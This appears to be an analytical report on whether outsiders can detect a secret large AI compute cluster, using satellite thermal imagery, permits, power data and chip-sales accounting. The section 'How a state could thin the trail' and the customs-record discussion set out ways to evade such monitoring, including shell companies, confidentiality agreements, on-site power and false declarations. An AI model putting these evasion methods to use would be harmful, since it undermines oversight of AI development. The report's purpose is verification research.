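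Satellites can do something similar at lower resolution. SatVu (2025), a London company that sells thermal images, released a picture with 3.5-metre pixels of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu explains that such pictures show which substations and cooling units are active, and claims they can reveal the start of operations days or weeks before an announcement. Its best published demonstration of a start-up is at a gas liquefaction plant rather than a data centre. One unit there gave off no detectable heat on 3 May 2026 and was clearly running by 9 July (SatVu, *Hot or Not*).

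If officials described a large building as empty or used for storage, a thermal image could show that they were wrong. It would not show what the building was for, because it cannot distinguish one kind of computing from another. Bitcoin mines, such as the Rockdale site, also turn large amounts of electricity into heat.

Thermal coverage has also been patchy. The Rockdale image came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu launched a replacement satellite on 30 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research, so there is no public record of how accurate it is for AI sites.

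### What stays invisible

In late 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to work out the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists accepted that images can't show hardware indoors, but replied that outsiders can still use them to independently check visible infrastructure and construction, and to roughly estimate capacity.

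Later work supports the reply on power, at least for capacity. Epoch AI's estimates are usually good enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one. Heim and Pilz were largely right about chips, since analysts get the type and number from sales data and company statements. The reply also depends on the analyst already having a site to check. The Federation of American Scientists itself considers images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

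Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment only if that equipment is visible. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that large data centres are discoverable because the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. However, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the largest known AI site by IT power, has no external cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead relies on images of the buildings, regulatory filings, the efficiency of the chips and reports by others. Amazon uses this design at many of its data centres, though Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

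The New Carlisle data center is too large to overlook. A medium-sized site of the same design would be harder to assess in a country that publishes no filings. An analyst could see large buildings, generators and perhaps a substation, but would have little basis for estimating how much computing went on inside.

The user of a data center is even harder to identify. Even for a well-studied Chinese site with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Images also can't show what the chips are working on.

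### Who controls the pictures

Outsiders also depend on the companies that sell the images. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, has more than 200 satellites and is the only commercial operator that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Reporters relied heavily on its pictures during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

On 6 March, Planet Labs announced that it would hold back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. The company said the delay was meant to stop adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies. Its competitor Vantor was also delaying or blocking images of the region by then, according to *US satellite firm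 extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026).

In early April the delay became indefinite. Planet Labs said, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to voluntarily withhold pictures of the area. The company withheld images taken since 9 March and expected the policy to last until the conflict ended. The Pentagon declined to comment on whether it had made such a request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

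Because the restricted area included the Gulf states, anyone repeating the Ajman study that spring could not have used Planet Labs' new pictures. The same could happen to people trying to monitor a secret project, especially an American one. A government on good terms with the main sellers may be able to cut off detailed images with a request, without a court order or new law. But it would still have to tell the companies which area to withhold, and their customers would notice the gap. Hiding one site this way could draw attention to it, unless the government could find a reason to withhold images of a whole region.

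## What do permits, electricity and land records reveal?

Paper records often show who owns a building and what the owner plans to add to it, which satellite images rarely do. In most of the United States, a company that wants to build a large data centre has to file documents with its county, its state and its electricity supplier, and anyone can read many of them. These documents also help analysts decide where to look in satellite images. When Epoch AI can't find a site in images, it searches for texts about it, and a permit often gives a more precise address.

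### One site on paper

Suppose a developer wants to build the site from the worked example, with 100,000 H100s and 174 to 203 MW of facility power, on farmland in an American county.

A secret project would start by buying land, and the county records the sale, usually within weeks, with the buyer and the parcel. Farmland normally needs rezoning or a special-use permit before anyone can put an industrial building on it, which means a public notice and often a hearing. The paperwork may not mention a data centre. According to UC Davis, most local rules had no such category before the current boom, so officials approved data centres as industrial or commercial sites.

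The developer then negotiates over tax with the local government, which often waives part of the property tax in return for investment and jobs. Elected members usually have to vote on the deal, and the agreement is likely to state how much the developer will spend and by when. Few kinds of building cost $5.5 billion, so a sum that large would narrow the possibilities. Epoch AI used an agreement like this in its work on Goodnight, a data centre belonging to the company Crusoe.

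At about the same time, the developer asks the utility for a grid connection. That request would be the most useful record because it gives the power demand years ahead, but outsiders seldom see it. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, notes that the public can download a queue of planned power plants but not one of data centres. Grid operators publish totals instead. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new load announcements in 2024, many of them for large data centres. An individual request may become public later if the utility needs a regulator's approval for a new line or substation.

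The air permit is often the most informative document. Data centres normally need one because their backup generators burn diesel, and the developer has to apply before installing them. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include the owner, the address, blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

Water and building permits usually come last. A water permit can show how much water the cooling system is allowed to use, and a building permit lists the floor area and often the contractor. Since most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, someone who reads all these records could know a site's size a year or more before it starts operating. Epoch AI considers permits among the most reliable sources about future plans, but plans change, and many governments don't put the documents online.

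### From generators to megawatts

Owners often install enough backup generators to carry the whole site at its peak, which gives a simple estimate:

Peak site power ≈ number of generators × capacity of each

The average generator at a Virginia data centre has a capacity of 2.5 MW, according to Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*. An analyst who found 80 generators of that size in a permit would therefore estimate a peak of about 200 MW, in line with the worked example.

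The estimate can be far too low. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much smaller than peak demand, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. A developer can pause a training run and restart it from a saved copy, so it needs less backup than a bank or a hospital. A secret project that served no customers could operate with very few generators.

It can also be too high, because owners buy spares and apply for generators at buildings they haven't filled or even started. Breathe Project, a clean-air group, reports that American data centres have 55 GW of diesel generators and used about 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. That use averages about 23 GW, so the generators could have supplied 2.4 times as much power as the data centres drew.

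The permit is also weak evidence of activity. According to Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), data centres typically use "synthetic minor" permits, in which the owner accepts a cap on emissions, often by limiting running hours, to avoid stricter rules. The emissions figure in such a permit is a legal limit, so an idle building could have the same figure as a busy one.

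These permits are still the best basis for a national list. Business Insider's reporters asked all 50 states and Washington, DC for the air permits that cover data-centre generators, then traced each applicant to its parent company (Business Insider, 2026). The 2025 version of their dataset contained 1,240 sites, according to *American Data Centers* (2025), a programmer's analysis of it.

An updated estimate shows how imprecise this method is for measuring power. Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) calculated that if every site with a permit by the end of 2025 came into use, together they would consume between 224 and 359 TWh a year, a range whose top is 60% above its bottom. Such a list would probably include a secret project that used an ordinary commercial building and applied for its permits. But the project would appear under the building owner's name,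 among more than a thousand others, and the permit would not identify who used the chips.

### The xAI turbines

An owner can also leave equipment out of its applications. This happened in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI announced in June 2024 that it would build a supercomputer, later called Colossus 1. The fullest account is *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers later sued the company. Local officials had negotiated with xAI in private for months and gave few details of how the site would get its power. Residents soon noticed gas turbines there. On 1 August SELC asked the county health department for any permits, and the department had none.

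In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines around the clock. On 9 April SELC had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. The mayor said that only 15 of them were running. On 24 April thermal images showed more than 30 in operation.

SELC gave notice in June that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and says that xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines. If so, xAI had not finished by 1 July, when SELC's thermal images still showed 24 turbines, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The county approved the permit for 15 the next day.

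Meanwhile xAI was preparing Colossus 2 in another part of the city. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced the site in March 2025 without details of its power supply. In May, *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that xAI was considering dozens more turbines, according to documents the company had sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in March. In July an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line.

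That month Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would be exempt from permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. xAI therefore did not have to file an application that the public could read. SELC says the first public sign that the turbines were running was noise complaints from neighbours in November. The NAACP sued in April 2026. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), its complaint cited at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. That is more than twice what the 100,000-chip site would draw.

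xAI got a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven in March 2026, after it had been running many of them for months. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources.

xAI had announced Colossus 1, but it was hard to learn how much equipment the site had. The company's permit application covered fewer than half of the turbines there. Correcting the number required observant neighbours, lawyers, a public records law, and the freedom to fly over the site. The Federation of American Scientists, which also studied Colossus, concluded that nobody should rely on permits and company timelines alone.

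The lawsuit also revealed military uses of AI that no permit would record. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was critical to the economy and the military, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). Terrill's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes a statement attached to the request by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Stanley disclosed that American forces had used Grok, xAI's model, to help strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of fighting in Iran. He also said that users of the Pentagon's Maven system processed nearly two billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day on a top-secret network. The court rejected the department's request in October.

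A government might have to choose between letting a pollution case over a secret site go ahead and telling a judge why the site matters. It might be able to explain in private, but the public would probably see that it had asked to do so.

### A spy agency's data centre in Utah

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, built a large data centre at Bluffdale, Utah, in the early 2010s. The agency did not hide the building, and officials attended the ground-breaking in 2011, but they described its purpose only in general terms.

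In 2012 the journalist James Bamford described the NSA's Utah data centre in *Wired*. The article put its cost at $2 billion and its power demand at 65 MW, to be supplied through its own substation. It also described four server halls of 25,000 square feet each, fuel for three days of backup power, and equipment to pump 1.7 million gallons of water a day. Builders, utilities and contractors need such details, so a government has trouble keeping them secret. Bamford relied mainly on former officials and other insiders for his account of what the NSA would do there. The article is therefore good evidence that open sources can reveal a site's physical features, but not that they can reveal its purpose.

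When the *Salt Lake Tribune* later asked the city of Bluffdale for the centre's water records, the NSA objected that people could use them to work out how much computing power the centre had. In 2014 a state records committee sided with the newspaper.

The agency's worry was reasonable in principle, but water use gives a very rough estimate of a site's power demand. The University of Michigan expects a planned 100 MW computing centre to use up to 650,000 gallons a day, or 6,500 gallons per megawatt. At that ratio, the Utah site's pumping capacity would correspond to about 260 MW, four times the reported demand. Cooling designs differ a great deal, and engineers size pumps for more than ordinary use.

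### The Los Alamos computing centre in Michigan

The Michigan project is a closer match for a secret AI programme because it combines a public institution with classified computing. The University of Michigan plans to build it in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight* (Gardner, 2026), the university bought 144 acres for the project in 2025, and taxpayers are providing $100 million of the funding.

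Several of the usual records are missing. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) reports that the university is exempt from local zoning and building laws and pays no property tax. The township therefore has no rezoning request to refuse and no tax agreement to publish. A Los Alamos spokesperson told Giella that the classified centre was not in the long-term budget plan of the agency that oversees the laboratory. A search of that plan for new computing projects would have missed the centre, even though both partners discuss it openly.

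Outsiders still learned the project's cost, size and power needs. The university's regents voted 7–1 in November 2026 to approve $785 million of construction costs, out of a total of $1.25 billion. The published plans include 20 acres for a substation, with 50 MW of power at first and possibly 100 MW later. The building would cover almost 300,000 square feet, about 50,000 of them for the university's unclassified work, according to News From The States.

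The weapons work became public at an open house in January 2026, when a reporter from the student newspaper *The Michigan Daily* asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory's part of the centre would support nuclear weapons research. Fitch said yes (The Michigan Daily, *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons*, 2026). ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that Fitch also said there would be two computers, one of which would handle only restricted weapons data.

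The university describes the centre differently. In a July letter to a member of Congress, it said the centre would not produce nuclear weapons, which is true but leaves out research on them. In November it sent residents a mailer saying the building was a "research computing center" and not a data centre (Gault, 2026, *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn’t Really a Data Center*). These statements are not a full cover, since the university also acknowledges the partnership and its national security work. But they show how easily an owner can describe a classified computing site in ordinary academic language. If Fitch had declined to answer, the building's size and power supply would not have settled the question.

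### Investment approvals in Xinjiang

China publishes less than the United States, but its local governments issue investment approvals and many buyers post public tenders. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used these documents and company filings to describe planned data centres in the country's western deserts. Chinese firms aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites, and most of the chips were to go to a single compound in Xinjiang. The United States had banned sales of those chips to China.

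Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data-centre projects in the last three months of 2024. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Bloomberg confirmed a construction site in Yiwu County, in the Gobi Desert.

The investigation is strong evidence that outsiders can learn about a project of this size from Chinese paperwork. The planned compound would have been in a remote region and about as large as the worked example, and the documents mentioned hardware that the compound's owners could not legally buy from the United States.

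An approval is much weaker evidence that chips were installed than that a company planned to install them. Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, went further than the documents, which recorded only what firms intended to install. American officials doubted that China could obtain so many chips, and Nvidia said that smuggled products were no basis for an efficient data centre. The plans may also be exaggerated, because a company that wants cheap land and power has reason to promise a large project.

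These firms were also not trying to hide. They wanted investors and customers, and local officials had reason to publicise new investment. A military programme, by contrast, could buy its equipment without a public tender and classify its approvals. Foreign researchers also have fewer records to work with than they once did. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that China had restricted overseas access to several databases, including procurement documents and company registrations.

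### How a state could thin the trail

Private developers already use most of the methods that a government would need to hide a project. Many ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing their plans. Officials who sign can't name the company or describe the project, sometimes until shortly before a vote. These agreements don't usually override public records laws, but the laws often let an agency withhold trade secrets. Yglesias (2026), in *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, tried to find out how many data centres American companies built in 2025 and couldn't. Someone who works on such deals said that companies treat some of the necessary information as commercial secrets. Confidentiality agreements would suit a secret programme because they are routine, and a county official who signed one would have no reason to suspect anything unusual.

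Developers also buy land and apply for permits through companies created for the purpose. Cleanview gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta. Reporters can often trace such a company through the addresses, signatures and consultants on its paperwork, as Business Insider did for permit applicants across the country. But if an intelligence agency paid a private contractor through a classified budget, the county's files would not show the payment, and reporters who traced the company to the contractor might wrongly think their search was complete.

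Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated on site that doesn't pass through the public grid. A data centre that uses it may need no large grid connection at first, and its consumption doesn't appear in the grid's figures. Business Insider found at least 20 permits for power plants meant to serve data centres. According to Scientific American, xAI chose on-site power because the grid couldn't deliver enough on the company's schedule. On-site generation is still hard to hide, because the turbines need a fuel supply and an air permit and show up in thermal images. In Southaven, the neighbours could also hear them.

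A project on federal land would also bypass local government. A county generally can't make a federal agency apply for zoning or a building permit, and the agency pays no property tax. Federal facilities must follow the Clean Air Act, but the president can exempt a particular source of pollution if the country's paramount interest requires it. Agencies can also classify parts of an environmental review. On a military base, guards and fences would keep away residents like those who first noticed xAI's turbines.

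If the project were built on a military base, a new 200 MW substation and a row of cooling towers would draw the attention of analysts who already watch such sites, and few would assume the building served a cloud company. A commercial site would produce far more paperwork, but nearly all of it would look ordinary.

### Electricity use as a signature

A large data centre runs day and night, so its electricity demand is high and almost flat, while an office block's demand falls in the evening. Anyone with the utility's records could find customers with this flat pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten list many besides data centres, including metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines.

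Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest facilities to distinguish from a secret AI cluster because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has identified 137 mining sites in the country with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, about what a site with 40,000 H100s would draw, and some reach 500 MW. The operators of a secret cluster could claim it was a mine, and its monthly electricity bills would be consistent with that.

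Detailed electricity records might distinguish AI training from cryptocurrency mining. Many miners switch off when electricity becomes expensive, which a developer in the middle of a training run would avoid. Training can also make demand swing within seconds, because thousands of chips start and pause together. But an analyst would need measurements from the site's meter, and operators can smooth out the swings with batteries. Koopmanschap and Barten classify this as monitoring that needs the utility's cooperation, which a journalist can't demand.

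As of 2026, the US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand for each large section of the grid and regular output figures for grid-connected power stations above 1 MW. Utilities treat an individual customer's consumption as confidential. A new 200 MW site would raise demand by only 1% in a section of the grid that averages 20,000 MW, and a mild summer could easily hide that increase. Utilities' demand forecasts and their requests to regulators for new lines are more useful, because a single large customer may be the reason for them.

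China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly national electricity use by broad sector, and provinces release their own figures. A 200 MW site running all year would use about 1.75 TWh, less than 0.02% of the roughly 10,000 TWh that China uses annually. Outsiders studying a particular site therefore depend on company filings, tenders and occasional reports of how full its buildings are, such as the one Epoch AI used for Horinger. If a programme issued none of these, the main public evidence of its electricity use would be its cooling equipment and perhaps a new power line.

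## Can outsiders account for the chips?

A secret project has to get its chips from one of very few manufacturers, so outsiders can start with chip production instead of searching for data centers. They estimate how many AI chips the industry has sold, subtract those whose owners they can name, and study the unattributed remainder. In principle, a state can't secretly own a cluster with more chips than this remainder.

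### From sales to owners

Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. A government that wants 100,000 leading chips has to get them from the same suppliers as everyone else, and the sale appears in some company's accounts.

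Those accounts record money, so Epoch AI divides revenue by price to get the number of chips. AMD, for example, disclosed $390 million in 2025 sales of the MI308X, a chip for the Chinese market. At $12,000 each, that is 32,500 chips. Nvidia's chips are harder to count because the company doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI infers the mix from comments Nvidia makes when it reports earnings.

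The next step is to divide the chips among owners. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spent on equipment and buildings. Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

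Smaller owners sometimes publish more. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, told investors it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it published only the megawatts, so Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power each type draws. Epoch AI calculated xAI's total from the capacity of its Colossus sites.

### The balance at the end of 2025

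Koopmanschap and Barten used these estimates in their July 2026 paper. They put the world total at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

These are actually H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million in the same unit. The other figures fit too. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding its estimates for xAI and CoreWeave gives 15.7 million:

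| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The unit matters to anyone looking for a hidden purchase. A buyer needs only about 40,000 Grace Blackwell chips to have 100,000 H100-equivalents.

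The balance is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million arrived that year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and shipments of Google's in-house chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If all of 2026 follows the trend, it will add about 34 million and bring the stock to roughly 54 million. If "everyone else" keeps a 17% share, that category will grow to about 9 million.

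### What the remainder can rule out

Most of the owners in the last category are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks small cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the category's Nvidia chips. Other chips go to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects outside the United States that governments promote but companies usually own. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tesla, also in this category, had 120,000 H100-equivalents. The category already includes some government computing, because some of its AMD chips for scientific computing go to American national laboratories.

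Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace a large share of the 4.5 million missing chips with more work, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The million is their judgement, and subtraction alone only gives a limit of 4.5 million, or 3.36 million outside China.

A secret project could have at most about a million H100-equivalents, and only if it owned every unattributed chip in the world, which is very unlikely. That many would draw about 1.2 GW of IT power at the efficiency of Stargate Abilene, more than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle. But a project well below this limit could still be large, since a million is about four times what OpenAI used to train Astra. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the worked example is a tenth of the limit.

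The accounts also aren't precise enough to show that such a cluster is missing. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's in-house chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the million Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be left over. Epoch AI also estimates that Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, which came to just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters. One percentage point of Nvidia's sales was therefore about 70,000 in those nine months, and Epoch AI adjusts some companies' shares by one or two points based on judgement. The remainder could easily be off by 100,000 even if nobody is hiding chips.

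Timing adds to the error. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and the chips may take more weeks or months to reach a data centre. Nvidia also had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which the totals leave out.

The method is best at ruling out very large secret purchases. A government could not have secretly bought 10 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, because there weren't enough unattributed chips. A secret purchase of 100,000 is possible, because it would not noticeably change the accounts.

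### How many chips reach China illegally

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese buyers have a reason to hide their purchases whatever they want the chips for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China despite the restrictions by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about a third of all the compute in China.

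The study estimated the same quantity in two ways. On the export side, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company, though the indictment gives details of only $510 million in servers reaching China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

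Epoch AI then lowered the total for possibly false allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters had found about 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. A rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%, so this assumption affects the result more than anything in the indictments. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those are a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught at similar rates. The export-side estimate had a median of 530,000.

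On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers who advertised openly, since selling these chips isn't illegal in China. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

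The combined range is narrower than either original range only because Epoch AI averaged two sets of simulated results. Averaging them would be fair if the two methods made unrelated errors, but five cases appear on both lists, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These don't give Epoch AI's estimate much independent support, because Zakaria started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI borrowed from the Center's model of the dealers. The analysts at SemiAnalysis say they have their own data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia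 chips had ended up in China. If that means IT power, it is roughly 1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is towards the top of Epoch AI's range but covers most of an additional year.

Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got their chips from server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, and that the largest customers kept theirs. If so, the smuggled chips are among the 3.36 million in the last category, and the median estimate of their number is about a fifth of that total.

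A total of 660,000 chips is enough for six of the clusters in the worked example, but it isn't evidence that any exist. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a 2,000-chip order was large enough to mention. A government programme could buy from these dealers, but it would compete with many commercial customers.

### Comparing two countries' customs records

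A shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' official statistics, as an export in one and an import in the other. Economists call these paired records mirror data, and a gap between them may mean that someone lied to one of the customs offices.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. We would expect a gap in this direction if the missing goods were restricted chips. An exporter in Malaysia faces American controls and, since July 2025, a Malaysian permit rule described in Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025), while an importer in China has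 much less reason to disguise the servers.

If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is a lot of compute. The $3.2 billion figure comes from comparing two public tables and, unlike the dealer model's estimate, doesn't depend on a guess about how many smugglers get caught.

Mirror gaps also have innocent causes. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Hong Kong, China may record it as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. "Servers" also includes ordinary machines with no AI chips. The comparison only works if at least one side records the shipment accurately. In October 2026 Malaysia stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips that the shipper had falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted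 $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A government importing such chips for a secret project could tell its customs office to record the same false description, and there would be no gap to find.

### Following individual shipments

Other researchers look for named buyers. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, published a study of restricted Nvidia chips in September 2026. C4ADS (2026) followed three routes into China:

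- **Procurement notices.** Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were parts of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.
- **Shipments.** Trade records for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
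- **Company ownership.** Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by the end of 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of independent investigators, used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, on their way to two Chinese companies. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (November 2026) reported on purchases by universities that the United States had blacklisted.

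This evidence is much more specific than an estimate from a model, because it identifies the institution and sometimes the contract, but it covers very few chips. At 56 chips every six months, the institutions in the procurement notices would need almost 900 years to collect 100,000. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it searched only six months of notices and counted only chips the documents named. The $13.4 million of shipments is less than 0.5% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian customs records.

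Chips sometimes turn up in unexpected documents. In late 2026, a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Shanghai appeared in Chinese financing records as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the equipment to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). The record existed because the borrower had to tell the lender what it was pledging. A programme with a government budget doesn't need to borrow against its servers, so it may leave no such record.

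### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is chip accounting applied to one company. Epoch AI's smuggling study cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the cluster in the worked example.

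The missing chips may not have gone to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a new site. Megaspeed says inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, and Nvidia has called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation* (2026) reports that the company calls its business lawful. Epoch AI accounted for this doubt by letting the number of diverted chips in its model go as low as zero.

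American officials are still investigating Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the investigation, which became a criminal one (The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026)). Both departments publicly confirmed the investigation in November 2026. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026)).

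Outsiders could find the imports and much of the ownership structure in commercial databases. But the figure of 50,000 missing chips depends on Nvidia's count at the sites, which a journalist couldn't have entered to do their own. Even with that count, investigators on two continents have spent two years on a single company without publicly establishing where the chips went.

### Chips made in China

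Chip accounting is much weaker for a country that makes its own chips. Nvidia has to report its revenue every quarter, whereas Epoch AI has to estimate Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips from analysts' estimates and media reports. Epoch also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, and says this may be wrong. Converting the chips to H100-equivalents adds another source of error, because Huawei's rated speeds may not reflect the chips' actual performance.

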